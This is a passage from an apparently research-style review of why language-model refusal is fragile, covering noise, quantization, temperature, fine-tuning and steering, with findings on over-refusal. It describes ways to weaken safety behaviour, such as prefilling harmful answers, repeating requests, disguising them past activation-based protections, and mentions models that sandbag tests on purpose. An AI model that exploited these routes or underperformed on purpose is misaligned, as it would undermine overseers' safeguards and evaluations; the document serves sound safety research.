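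The formula also implies that stronger control cannot make up for a missing cue. If a disguised request has an h of 0, the model refuses it 2.3% of the time however large g is. Stronger control doesn't reduce false alarms either. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) compared two defences that used the same harm detector. When the detector flagged a request, one amplified the model's own refusal direction and the other returned a canned refusal. The shared detector limited both defences, so they were equally successful against attacks and refused similar shares of a difficult set of harmless requests (46.3% and 47.5%).

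### Telling weak control from weak detection

To tell control failure from cue failure, researchers have to measure how well the model detects harm internally. They can do this with a probe, a simple classifier trained to recognise harmful requests from the model's activations. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) calls the learned link between what a model detects and how it responds "routing", and attributes a change to routing if an intervention alters the response but leaves detection intact. If refusal falls and the probe's harm signal stays the same, control has probably failed. If the signal falls too, cue failure is at least part of the cause.

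The probe has to measure the signal that refusal depends on. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* compared refusal with moral judgement by copying activations between 42 pairs of matched requests in an OLMo model. Copying only the part along 16 directions for moral content reproduced 66% of the full effect on moral judgement, but only 24% of the full effect on refusal. The sample is small, and a statistical test of the difference was inconclusive. If the result holds, a probe for moral knowledge could remain accurate after the model had lost the narrower sign of harm that triggers refusal. In a Llama model, refusal seemed to draw on moral content as broadly as moral judgement did, so the right probe may differ between models.

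Asking the model whether a request is harmful is not a safe substitute, because the Qwen model answered no and still refused. Repairing the model doesn't identify the fault either, because in the threshold model, doubling the harm signal restores refusal to 97.7% whether g or h had fallen by half.

### Disturbances and the results that would count against the prediction

Each cause suggests different disturbances, and each makes a prediction that could turn out to be wrong.

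| Cause | Disturbances that should produce it | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| General noise | Rounding the parameters, damaging them at random, choosing words more randomly | Only one kind of error becomes more common |
| Control failure | Steering against refusal, some kinds of further training, forcing the first words of an answer | The harm signal falls along with refusal |
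| Cue failure | Ciphers, rare languages, unusual formats, harm spread over many steps | The harm signal is as strong as for a plain request |
| Raised drive | Training that rewards compliance, pressure to finish a task | Over-refusal stays the same or rises |
| Knowledge loss | Heavy damage, long training on other material | The model still judges harm correctly |

The comparison with inhibition also makes a broader prediction of selective loss, meaning that a disturbance should reduce refusal much more than general ability. If most disturbances reduced both about equally, or made models refuse more, the argument that refusal is fragile because it is a gate would fail, even if refusal is a gate.

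Selective loss is hard to measure because any behaviour with a small margin will look fragile, whether or not it involves inhibition. In the threshold model, a request with a sum of 2 has a margin of two standard deviations, and doubling the noise lowers the refusal rate by 13.6 percentage points. With a margin of four standard deviations, the same change would lower it by about 2 points. Researchers therefore need to compare refusal with tasks that the undisturbed model performs about as reliably.

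Selective loss of refusal might also have a simpler explanation. Refusal is among the last things a model learns, and a disturbance might erase whatever training added last. In the OLMo model, the directions for moral content had almost reached their final form by the end of pretraining, whereas the refusal direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with its nearest counterpart in the base model. A good test would compare refusal with a behaviour that is also learned in post-training but suppresses nothing, such as putting answers in a required format. If formatting failed as early as refusal, the loss of refusal could be explained without a failure of inhibition.

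### Where brains and models differ

Several things that matter in the brain, including fatigue, have no counterpart in a language model. A model's parameters stay the same during use, so the same network processes the first request of the day and the thousandth. If a model's refusals weaken during a long conversation, the cause must lie in the text it is processing.

Models also have no chemical inhibition. Many nerve cells in the brain specialise in inhibiting others by releasing a chemical messenger, usually GABA. Alcohol and sedatives can affect this signalling across much of the brain at once. A model's parameters are positive or negative numbers, and the same artificial neuron can make one word more likely and another less likely, so a model has no equivalent of a drug that acts on inhibition alone.

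Jackson expected disease to undo the newest levels of the nervous system first. A model might also lose its latest training first. But models do not develop as children do, so the order of loss would depend on how the training changed the model's parameters, not on evolution or growth.

Researchers can copy a model exactly, damage the copy and start again, but they cannot return an injured brain to its earlier state. *Bridging Brains and Models* disabled the specialised parts of a language model one at a time and restored the model after each test. In *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models*, repeating a lesion reproduced the damaged answer word for word. Studies of stroke patients lack this precision because doctors rarely have measurements from before the stroke and no two strokes are identical. A patient's brain may also reorganise after an injury, while a damaged model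 stays as it is unless somebody retrains it.

The kind of damage differs too. Setting parameters to zero silences part of a network, but injured brain regions often remain active. For this reason, *Bridging Brains and Models* replaced the parameters with random numbers of a suitable size, which destroyed what that part had learned but kept signals flowing.

Damaged models and patients also make different errors, even when researchers score them on the same scale. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* compared damaged models with 6,000 samples of human speech, five sixths of them from people with aphasia. Repetitive loops appeared in 43.4% of the models' outputs and 10.9% of the human samples, while unclear meaning appeared in 14.4% of the models' outputs and 45.2% of the human samples. The study concludes that aphasia reflects how the human brain in particular learns and processes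 language. Likewise, comparing refusal with inhibitory control can suggest that control might fail while ability survives, but not that the failure will resemble a frontal syndrome.

### Why experiments need random damage

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* shows how easily a disturbance can seem to confirm a theory. The researchers found 54 sets of attention heads whose removal led a classifier to label a model's answer as aphasic speech. They also calculated a direction for each type of aphasia from the model's activations on transcripts of patients and healthy speakers. If removing a set of heads worked through one of these directions, removing that direction should reverse the effect.

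This stopped 53 of the 54 answers from counting as the intended type of aphasia, but removing a random direction did the same in 50 or 51 cases. The models had not recovered, since the classifier labelled 52 of the 53 answers as machine gibberish and none as healthy speech. Almost any disturbance would have passed the test, because passing only required a particular kind of answer to disappear.

A refusal rate has the same weakness, since damage that turns every reply into nonsense also brings the rate to zero. Experimenters therefore have to check whether the replies give real help and compare the targeted damage with random damage of the same size.

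The aphasia study used random directions as controls. Studies that damaged random parts of a model had mixed results. *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026) gives an example from only one prompt, "How are you today?" A model with random damage to 2% of its units answered normally, but targeted damage of the same size reduced one model's reply to little more than "Yes".

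Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, found almost no advantage for targeted damage. They added noise to a model that names pictures and compared its errors with those of 278 people with aphasia. They tried 4,000 combinations of the noise's layer, extent and strength, and for 79.5% of the patients they found one that matched in all seven categories of response. Confining the noise to the units most involved in naming changed the rate of good matches by only about one percentage point.

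Experiments on refusal can use random damage as a control. If deleting selected parameters lowers refusal and deleting random ones does not, the selected parameters have a special role. Orgad and colleagues' deletions of the parameters for harmful answers passed a test of this kind. Random damage can also test whether refusal is fragile. Targeted deletion is weak evidence about fragility, because an accident is unlikely to hit exactly the selected parameters. Researchers instead need to increase random damage step by step and record how fast refusal and other abilities decline.

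Researchers also need to test the damaged model on requests they did not use to choose the damage. In the aphasia study, the specific effects of the Broca and Wernicke lesions rarely carried over to other prompts (1 of 184 answers), although most of the lesions still damaged the model's language in general. Likewise, "refusal heads" chosen for their effect on a few dozen harmful requests might matter only for those requests.

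## Effects of noise, compression and random sampling on refusal

If refusal is a fragile inhibitory mechanism, untargeted disturbances should weaken it before they weaken general ability. For language models, such disturbances include added noise, lower numerical precision and more random sampling, which are comparable to alcohol, sedatives and sleep loss in people.

### Alcohol, sedatives and sleep loss

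In stop-signal experiments, a moderate dose of alcohol usually causes a selective loss: people are slower to stop, but their ordinary responses often change little. Some of this apparent slowness may come from missed stop signals. Sleep loss is less selective, because after a night awake people more often press when they should refrain and also miss more of the stimuli that require a press.

Benzodiazepines are sedatives that strengthen inhibition by the neurotransmitter GABA. They normally calm people, but a few patients become agitated instead, which doctors call paradoxical disinhibition. The cause is uncertain, but the leading theory is that the drug inhibits the cortex, which then restrains other parts of the brain less. If so, strengthening inhibition between nerve cells can weaken control over behaviour. However, the reaction is uncommon, so inhibiting the cortex does not reliably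 cause disinhibition.

### Random noise in the activations

In *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails*, Shahani, Miandoab and Scheutz (2025) added random Gaussian noise to the activations of several open models. Harmful outputs rose by up to 27%, while step-by-step reasoning stayed largely intact. This is the clearest evidence that untargeted damage affects refusal first.

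Deeper safety training gave no extra protection, which is surprising because in the threshold model, stronger control leaves a wider margin against noise. Perhaps the training made refusals more frequent or more polished without widening that margin.

Noise can also release abilities that a model holds back. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2025) applied noise to models that deliberately do badly in tests, in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*. Random noise cannot teach a model anything, so the model must already have had any ability that appears under noise.

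### How rounding disturbs a model

Few people add noise to a chatbot, but many compress one. Quantization stores a model's numbers at lower precision, which saves memory. Parameters typically take up 16 bits each. With 4 bits there are only 16 possible values, and each parameter moves to the nearest one. In the simplest scheme, the gap between neighbouring values is

step = (largest value − smallest value) / (2^b − 1)

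where b is the number of bits. If a group of parameters runs from −0.3 to 0.3, the 4-bit step is 0.6/15, or 0.04. A parameter of 0.13 becomes 0.14, and no parameter moves by more than 0.02. With 8 bits the step is 17 times smaller.

Compression errors look random, but unlike the noise in the threshold model, they are fixed once the model is compressed. They can still act like noise because they affect each request differently, but they can also push most requests in the same direction, as a change in control or drive would.

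### Compressed models that pass a quality check

Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, examined 51 versions of six models with up to about 7 billion parameters. Nine versions were "hidden dangers", meaning that a quality score fell by no more than two points while refusal of harmful requests fell by at least ten points. Seven of the nine were made with AWQ or GPTQ, two widely used 4-bit rounding methods, though these methods produced only 11 of the 51 versions. The table shows four of the seven.

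| Model and method | Change in quality score | Change in refusal (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Phi-2, GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Mistral 7B, GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |

The quality score, BERTScore, measures how closely an answer resembles a reference answer. Rounding is unlikely to make a small model much better, so a gain of eight points suggests that the score reflects something other than ability, such as style. How far refusal fell is also uncertain. When a judge model classified the refusals, the largest drop was 57 points for AWQ and 51 for GPTQ. These drops are still very large, and a developer who checked only quality would have missed them.

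Milder compression had a much smaller effect. In the GGUF family of formats, versions with roughly 5 to 8 bits changed the judged refusal rate by less than three points.

Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, tested nine models at three levels of precision and six temperatures, which control how randomly a model chooses its words. In seven of the nine, 4-bit compression with AWQ left the success rate of attacks unchanged or lowered it. The clearest loss of safety was in SmolLM3-3B, where the rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. This model was already the weakest before compression, as one would expect if refusals with small margins fail first.

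### Lost refusals at almost unchanged perplexity

Developers often check a compressed model by its perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts text:

perplexity = e^(average of −log P(next token))

Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, measured perplexity and refusal in 11 models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. A perplexity of 10 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely tokens. Without changing the parameters, they rounded the numbers in the key-value cache, which stores information about earlier tokens that attention uses at each new step. They counted how many of the original model's refusals turned into compliance.

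With a 4-bit cache, Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals while its perplexity rose only to 1.03 times its original value, which fits the prediction of selective loss. Llama 3.1 8B showed the reverse, losing just 1.7% of its refusals at 3 bits although its perplexity had risen to 31. Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5-7B broke down more generally. Gemma lost 0.8% of its refusals at 3 bits and 91.8% at 2 bits, where its perplexity also rose sharply. Qwen lost 90.3% at 4 bits, but its perplexity was already 1,803 times the original at 6 bits, and its score on a test of following instructions had dropped from 69.5% to 16.8%.

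Even the Mistral result doesn't show that refusal is especially fragile, because it compares refusal only with perplexity. Perplexity averages over every token, and small errors hardly affect most tokens, while refusal is a single decision that a small error can change. The same rounding might also change 15% of Mistral's close decisions about grammar or arithmetic without much effect on perplexity.

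### Where the refusal signal sits

Xu and colleagues explain the differences between models geometrically. Each position in the lists of numbers in the cache is called a channel, and a few channels, the outliers, vary much more than the rest. If a whole layer shares one rounding step, the outliers determine its size. For example, if the widest channel spans 30 units, 4-bit rounding has a step of 2 units, which removes nearly all variation in a channel that spans only one unit. If refusal depends on such narrow channels, it disappears while the wider ones survive.

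Giving each channel its own step should then rescue refusal. The average squared rounding error is proportional to the square of the step, so the share of the error that this removes from the refusal channels is

share removed = 1 − (average of r²) / R²

where r is the range of a refusal channel and R the range of the widest channel in the layer. If R is 30 and every r is 3, separate steps remove 99% of the error. If every r is 27, the refusal channels are themselves outliers and separate steps remove only 19%.

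Xu and colleagues tested this by rounding only the most sensitive layer of each model, once with a shared step and once with separate steps. Separate steps preserved 50% to 100% of the refusals lost with a shared step. This supports the explanation for models whose refusal depends on quiet channels. But the study has no clear example of refusal that depends mainly on outliers, for which the figure would be close to zero.

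They also argue that refusal is 100 to 1,000 times more vulnerable to rounding than the activations as a whole, because it uses a few dimensions that carry little energy. The argument is plausible because the refusal direction lies among the least variable dimensions in some models. But they chose the factor to match the gap between refusal and perplexity that it is meant to explain.

The number of sensitive layers also varied between models. Rounding the first layer alone to 3 bits removed 68.8% of Qwen2.5-7B's refusals. Yi-1.5-9B has 48 layers, and rounding any one of 33 of them removed more than 10% of its refusals. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou conclude in *The Channel Geometry of Refusal* that the post-training recipe, not the architecture, determines how widely refusal is distributed within a model. If so, developers might be able to train models whose refusal is harder to disable.

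### Rounding compared with noise of the same size

*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) tested whether any disturbance as large as rounding would do the same damage, using three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters.

Rounding the parameters to 4 bits had opposite effects on two of the models. When Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a harmful answer, the compressed Qwen2.5-3B gave a harmful continuation in 24.2% of cases, up from 18.0% before compression, according to a judge model. Kaya's own labels showed a larger but less certain rise of 19.4 points (95% interval 6 to 33). Compression reduced Llama 3.2 3B's rate of compliance with 400 jailbreak prompts from 45.0% to 34.8%. Qwen3-4B showed no significant change in either test.

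Kaya then built further versions of the two affected models from the formula

new parameters = W + a × E

where W stands for the original parameters and E for the rounding errors. When a is 1, this gives the compressed model, and when a is −1, it reverses every error. Six more versions of each model contained the same errors in shuffled order, or random noise of the same size. If refusal were fragile to any disturbance this large, all of these versions should have weakened it.

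Harmful compliance rose by an average of 0.4 points in the six random versions of Qwen and fell by an average of 1.1 points in those of Llama, but neither average differed significantly from zero. Individual versions changed by as much as seven points, some up and some down. Doubling the real errors enlarged both original effects. Reversing the errors reversed the sign of both estimates, although neither reversed effect was significant by itself.

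Random damage of this size, about 9% of the size of the parameters, therefore did not consistently weaken refusal. This is compatible with the experiment by Shahani and colleagues, who added noise to the activations and did not match it to rounding errors. It also suggests why studies of compression disagree, since each compressed version has its own errors and may refuse more or less as a result. Kaya found no effect in either model with a popular 4-bit GGUF format. In Llama, errors half the normal size lowered compliance by 5.8 points while raising perplexity by only about 0.5%.

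Counting only lost refusals, as Xu and colleagues did, can make compression seem to weaken refusal when the overall rate has barely changed. In Kaya's experiment, rounding to 8 bits changed the verdict on 3 to 10% of prompts when the beginning of the answer was supplied, but gained and lost refusals nearly cancelled out. Xu's Llama model lost only 0.8% of its refusals at 4 bits, so such reversals are probably too rare on plain requests to explain all of the 15.2% that Mistral lost.

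### Whether over-refusal rises as well

Noise should make a model refuse more harmless requests and fewer harmful ones. With a 2-bit cache, Yi-1.5-9B refused 85.2% of harmless requests, up from 2.0%, and complied with 54.9% of the unsafe requests it had previously refused.

The damaged model refused harmless requests more often than harmful ones. Noise alone can't produce this result in the threshold model, where even unlimited noise would only bring both refusal rates to 50%. Something else must have contributed, possibly garbled replies that the automatic judge mistook for refusals.

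Kaya's results differ under milder compression. The table shows the percentage-point changes after 4-bit rounding for jailbreak prompts and for harmless requests written in the same style.

| Model | Compliance with harmful requests | Refusal of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | −2.3 | −1.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −10.3 | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | +3.8 | −8.6 |

Llama refused more requests, both harmful and harmless, while Qwen3 refused fewer of both, though its change on harmful requests was not significant after correction for multiple tests. In the threshold model, these shifts correspond to a lower drive to comply in Llama and a higher one in Qwen3, rather than to more noise. The comparison on harmless requests was exploratory, so it needs repeating. Kadadekar's measurements can't confirm or rule out this pattern because they cover refusal only of harmful requests.

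### Internal signs that miss the damage

Kadadekar tried four internal measurements on 17 model versions, and none identified the dangerous ones. For instance, the refusal direction barely changed in any compressed model (cosine similarity above 0.97), including those that had stopped refusing.

Cosine similarity doesn't measure how far a request moves the activations along the direction, which might matter more. Kaya measured that distance and found that rounding moved Qwen2.5-3B away from refusal, but one of the random versions and another 4-bit format moved it nearly as far without making it more compliant. In Kadadekar's data, neurons associated with safety had 1.39 times as much rounding error as others, but this was true of both safe and dangerous versions.

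The wording of the replies was more informative. Dangerous versions tended to lose their stock refusal openings and begin their replies in more varied ways. A score based on four such features flagged all ten versions that Kadadekar considered dangerous or nearly so, and cleared 23 of the 45 compressed versions. Kadadekar tuned the score on these same versions, so it may do worse on new ones.

### Larger losses outside English

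Most safety training data is in English, so refusals in other languages may have smaller margins. Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026), in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, gave harmful requests to three models in English, Korean and Arabic. The table shows the share of safe answers before and after 4-bit rounding.

| Model and method | English | Korean | Arabic |
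|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, GPTQ | 83% → 79% | 15% → 7% | 32% → 15% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AWQ | 83% → 81% | 15% → 10% | 32% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPTQ | 87% → 87% | 81% → 74% | 81% → 72% |
| Gemma 7B, GPTQ | 93% → 93% | 51% → 44% | 57% → 56% |

The first row does not show a selective loss, because GPTQ also cut that model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about safety from 77% to 35%. AWQ left the accuracy almost unchanged, so the second row is better evidence of one. Al Hakim and colleagues put nonsensical answers in a separate category, so a fall in safe answers may partly reflect worse Korean or Arabic.

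Nonsensical replies can distort results much more than this. Another compression method, SmoothQuant, left Gemma producing only invalid or irrelevant replies. On two other tests, automatic judges still scored every reply as a successful attack.

### Random choice of words

A chatbot usually picks each token partly at random. The model gives every possible token a score s, and the chance of picking it is

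P(token) proportional to e^(s/T)

where T is the temperature. At a temperature of 0, the program always takes the token with the highest score. Suppose a reply can open with a refusal or with help, and the refusal scores two points more. The chance of a refusal is then 98% at a temperature of 0.5 and 88% at 1. If help scores two points more, the same change raises the chance of a refusal from 2% to 12%. Temperature therefore makes close decisions less predictable in both directions.

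Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful requests to four models, 20 times each, across four temperatures. Depending on the model, the verdict (refusal, partial help or compliance) varied for 18 to 28% of the requests. With the temperature fixed at 0, it still varied for 5 to 12%, which Larsen attributes to tiny differences in computation and inconsistent judging. At temperature 1, it varied for 13 to 24%. In one Llama model that Larsen examined more closely, verdicts were least stable for requests for copyrighted text and most stable for requests about self-harm, presumably because the model's training was clearer about what to refuse on self-harm.

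Average compliance did not rise in the same way. In Larsen's study it was lowest at a temperature of 1, perhaps because some replies were too incoherent to be useful. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 made Llama-based models more harmful but had no discernible effect on Mistral-based ones. In one example from *Q-resafe* (2025), a Llama 2 model refused at a temperature of 0.9 but not at 0.7.

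Prasad and Pal also found that temperature mainly affects the stability of models' decisions. In vulnerable models, up to 53.0% of decisions were unstable at a temperature of 1, even where the average attack success rate changed little. Compression and temperature together usually did no more harm than the sum of their separate effects.

A stable average refusal rate offers little protection when users can repeat a request. If a model complies with a harmful request 5% of the time and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

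### Protecting the parts that matter for safety

If rounding harms refusal through a few sensitive parts, developers can keep those parts at full precision. Xu and colleagues did this with the first two layers of Qwen2.5-7B's cache. The share of lost refusals fell from 90.3% to 1.9%, and the cache needed only 7% more memory. When they instead protected two layers chosen by how the model distributes its attention, the share was still 88.9%, so the choice of layers mattered. But Qwen had also lost much of its general ability, and the protection may have restored that ability as a whole rather than refusal in particular.

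When refusal depends on many layers, protecting it takes more memory or is less effective. Phi-3.5-mini needed 15 protected layers and 47% more memory. For Mistral-7B, the best method used a separate rounding step for every 64 channels, which reduced the loss from 15.2% to 7.3%. In the eight models with a substantial loss, the recommended protection prevented 52% to 98% of it.

Al Hakim and colleagues choose individual parameters instead of layers:

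safety score = (sensitivity of safety) − β × (sensitivity of general ability)

A parameter's sensitivity is its average squared gradient, which is large if a small change in the parameter would greatly change the model's error on safety examples or on ordinary text. β sets the balance between the two. The method adds a similar score for fairness and leaves the highest-scoring 60% of parameters unrounded. With 60% of the parameters at 16 bits and the rest at 4, the average is 11.2 bits, so the model shrinks by only 30%, compared with 75% if every parameter were rounded to 4 bits.

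The protected Llama model gave safe answers to 66% of the Korean requests, compared with 10% for ordinary AWQ and 15% for the original. Preserving the original's safety would not explain a 51-point gain over it, so rounding the other parameters must have changed the model's behaviour in some further way, perhaps by making it refuse more in general. Protecting only 20% of the parameters, for an average of 6.4 bits per parameter, still kept attack success below the original's on two English tests, but it lowered accuracy on the safety questions by about 2.7 points.

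Pruning saves computation by leaving out parts of a model. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (Patel, Gervacio and colleagues, 2025) uses a method that chooses which channels to skip while the model runs. With 30% of the channels skipped, a Llama 2 model refused 38% of the test prompts, compared with 32% when channels were removed at random. When the researchers reserved some of the remaining places for the channels most active on harmful prompts, refusal rose to 57%. They did not measure general ability, so the experiment can't show whether refusal failed before other abilities did. This protection also switches on only if a prompt's activations look more like those for known harmful prompts than those for harmless ones, so a request that hides its purpose well enough could evade both the refusal and the protection.

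## Effects of further training and of steering

Companies often fine-tune a finished chatbot, which means training it further, for example to make it better at medicine or at serving their own customers. Both fine-tuning and steering can weaken refusal even when their purpose is harmless.

### Refusals lost to harmless training

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) drew attention to the loss of safety behaviour after fine-tuning on ordinary data. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions with helpful answers. One pass through the data raised the model's rate of harmful answers from 5.5% to 31.8%. In a Llama 2 model, the rate rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. Adding as many as 1,000 examples of safe replies to GPT-3.5's fine-tuning data lowered its rate only to about 20%.

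In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on only 100 Alpaca examples, using each example five times. They did this with ordinary chat models and with versions that had already received extra refusal training. The table shows the models' unsafe answers to harmful requests and their accuracy on MMLU and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short texts.

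| Model | Unsafe answers | MMLU | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.2% → 75.4% | 68.6% → 55.0% | 83.7% → 75.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.3% → 63.6% | 74.3% → 69.7% | 85.9% → 85.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 256 extra refusals | 0% → 72.4% | 74.0% → 70.9% | 85.4% → 85.2% |

The Qwen models show a clear selective loss of safety behaviour, while the Llama model also lost much of its general knowledge. Extra refusal training reduced unsafe answers to zero but gave little or no protection afterwards, so a model with a perfect refusal rate can still have a small safety margin.

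One case from Guo and colleagues counts against the idea that refusal failed only because models lose their latest training first. They also taught models other material and then gave them the same 100 examples. The teaching raised Qwen's score on questions about news articles from 32.1 to 39.4, and the examples lowered it to 37.9. Qwen therefore kept about four fifths of its gain, whereas most of its refusals disappeared. The evidence is limited to this case because in the other three the teaching had raised the score by two points or less, which left little to lose.

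Training on a few examples can weaken refusal even when those examples do little to push the model's parameters against it. Guo and colleagues trained the Llama model on the 100 Alpaca examples that conflicted least with safety. It still gave unsafe answers to 52.7% of harmful requests, compared with 76.2% after training on random examples. When they chose the examples by a second method, the figure was 66.7%. The degree of conflict therefore affects how much refusal is lost.

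Their own explanation concerns how sensitive refusal is to small changes in the parameters. They measure this with

sharpness = largest average of (v · g)² over all directions v of length one

where g is the gradient of the log probability of a refusal. If sharpness is high, a small step in the worst direction greatly changes how likely a refusal is. After the 100 examples, sharpness in part of the last layer was 11.2 times as high for refusals, but only 1.2 times as high for answers to science questions. Guo and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning leaves the recognition of harm intact and disrupts the late steps that turn it into a refusal.

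They also copied activations from the original model into the fine-tuned one. Copying the last layer's activations restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusal words over compliant ones. This is limited evidence about where in the network the damage arose, because the last layer's activations almost completely determine the scores for the next word. Copying them should restore the preference wherever the damage arose.

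### Whether the model still recognises harm

Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, ran the test that distinguishes control failure from cue failure. They trained probes to tell harmful from harmless requests in eight chat models, then applied the probes unchanged to 138 fine-tuned versions. Harmful compliance had risen by at least ten percentage points in 84 of these versions.

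They measured how far apart the probe places the two kinds of request:

separation = (average score for harmful − average score for harmless) / standard deviation

The table shows the median separation after fine-tuning as a share of its original value. The probes read the activations at the last token of the request and the last token before the reply.

| Requests and position | Refusal kept | Refusal weakened |
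|---|---|---|
| Main set, end of request | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Main set, just before reply | 0.87 | 0.38 |
| Other sources, end of request | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Other sources, just before reply | 0.89 | 0.46 |

In the main set, the signal at the end of the request remained even in a model that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. The signal just before the reply shrank as compliance rose, and shrank most for the requests that a model went on to answer. This pattern fits control failure much better than cue failure. On requests from other sources, the signal at the end of the request also weakened a little, so some loss of recognition may contribute.

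The second signal is weaker evidence about what causes the lost refusals. In the original models, it also flagged 47 to 83% of a set of harmless requests that look harmful, so it seems to track the inclination to refuse more than harm itself. A fall in this signal is therefore partly another measure of the model refusing less. Cao and colleagues do not claim that the fall causes the lost refusals.

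It is harder to say whether control fell or the drive to comply rose. Guo and colleagues estimated which words each layer of the fine-tuned model favoured. Support for refusal words still grew through the later layers, but support for compliant words grew earlier and ended higher. This looks like a stronger drive to comply, but weaker control could have the same result, because only the difference between the two support scores affects what the model writes.

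In experiments by Cao and colleagues, training on Alpaca weakened refusal in all 21 fine-tuned versions of the seven main models, while training on a set of maths problems weakened it in only one of the seven. Both datasets contain only helpful answers, so a general drive to answer can't be the whole cause, although Alpaca might strengthen a drive that applies only to open-ended instructions.

### Preventing and repairing the loss

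One way to limit the damage is to change less of the model. LoRA does this by freezing the original parameters and training a small set of additional ones. With LoRA, the Llama model's rate of unsafe answers was 2.4% after training on 100 Alpaca examples, but 44.8% after 5,000. With a method that seeks parameters with low sharpness, the rate was already 63.3% after 100 examples.

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) gives a mathematical reason why protection might wear off. Training may start in a direction that leaves refusal intact, but the curvature of the training loss then bends it towards the parameters on which refusal depends. Defences that constrain only the initial direction do not account for this. Under the paper's conditions, the damage grows with the fourth power of training time, so doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16.

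Measured compliance rises earlier than this curve would suggest. In the runs by Cao and colleagues that weakened refusal, harmful compliance typically rose by 22 points, with nine of those points coming in the first eighth of training. Under a fourth-power law, only about 1/4,000 of the damage would occur that early. This doesn't refute the law, because it describes a loss, whereas a compliance rate can level off. But a developer who expects early training to be safe could be badly wrong.

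Restoring safe behaviour takes far fewer examples than removing it. Guo and colleagues needed only ten safety examples to bring unsafe answers back to zero after the 100-example training, and 50 after training on 5,000. Starting the reply with "I'm sorry" also cut the rate of unsafe answers, in one Llama model from 59.6% to 2.1%. This is weak evidence that the original safety training survived, because even a base model tends to continue an apology as a refusal. Fast retraining is better evidence, but, as with relearning an extinguished fear, it needs a comparison, in this case with a model that never learned to refuse.

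### Safety masked by specialist skills

Yisen Wang's group at Peking University, with colleagues in Germany, studied models trained much more heavily to reason in writing. In a talk on this work, *Finding & Reactivating Safety Mechanisms of Post-Trained LLMs*, Wang (2025) concludes that post-training "does not erase safety, it masks it".

Li, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms*, began with two reasoning models from DeepSeek. The one based on Llama gave harmful answers to 33% of requests on the JailbreakBench test. Adding examples of refusals to the prompt reduced this to 17%, but also lowered accuracy on maths problems from 88% to 77%. Li and colleagues suspected that reasoning was suppressing the models' safety behaviour.

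To test this, they scored parameters much as Si and colleagues did, then deleted those that ranked in the top 40% for reasoning but not in the top 30% for safe replies. This sharply reduced harmful answers, whereas deleting a random 20% of parameters made no difference.

The comparison is not quite fair, because the targeted deletion spared the parameters most important for safe replies and the random deletion did not. Sparing those parameters while damaging the rest might favour refusal even if reasoning had never suppressed it. A better control would spare the same parameters and delete others at random. Li and colleagues also chose their settings by the safety score on JailbreakBench, one of the two tests they report. They do not report whether the damaged models still wrote coherent replies.

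A method called SafeReAct repairs the unpruned models with light LoRA training. It trains a model to keep its activations on reasoning tasks unchanged while making its activations on harmful requests resemble those of its pruned version. The pruned version is also given a reminder not to write anything harmful. The training includes no written refusals. Harmful answers from the Llama-based model fell from 33% to zero, while its maths accuracy fell only from 88% to 87%. In a medical model, harmful answers fell from 66% to 6%, and its score on a medical exam fell by three points. Refusals of harmless requests rose by no more than about two points.

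These results show that safe behaviour is easy to obtain in such models, but they show less clearly that the old behaviour is coming back. Li and colleagues say that the DeepSeek models did not start from safety-trained ones, so it is uncertain what safety mechanism reasoning could have masked. OpenThinker-7B is a better test because it was built from a safety-trained Qwen model. SafeReAct reduced its rate of harmful answers from 43% to zero, but the pruning experiment did not include this model.

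If masking is the right description, safety is itself the suppressed behaviour. The model had been trained to refuse, later training in reasoning displaced refusal, and weakening reasoning let refusal return. Whether refusal inhibits other behaviour or is itself inhibited then depends on which training came last. Masking also does not require an inhibitory mechanism, since stronger reasoning could make refusal rarer just by competing with it.

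### Steering towards obedience and tidy formats

Steering changes no parameters, so its effects end when the developer switches it off. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) tested two vectors that developers might use. They derived one from replies to harmless instructions, some beginning with compliance and others with refusal, and used it to stop models refusing harmless requests. They derived the other from requests with and without an instruction to answer in JSON, a format that other software can read.

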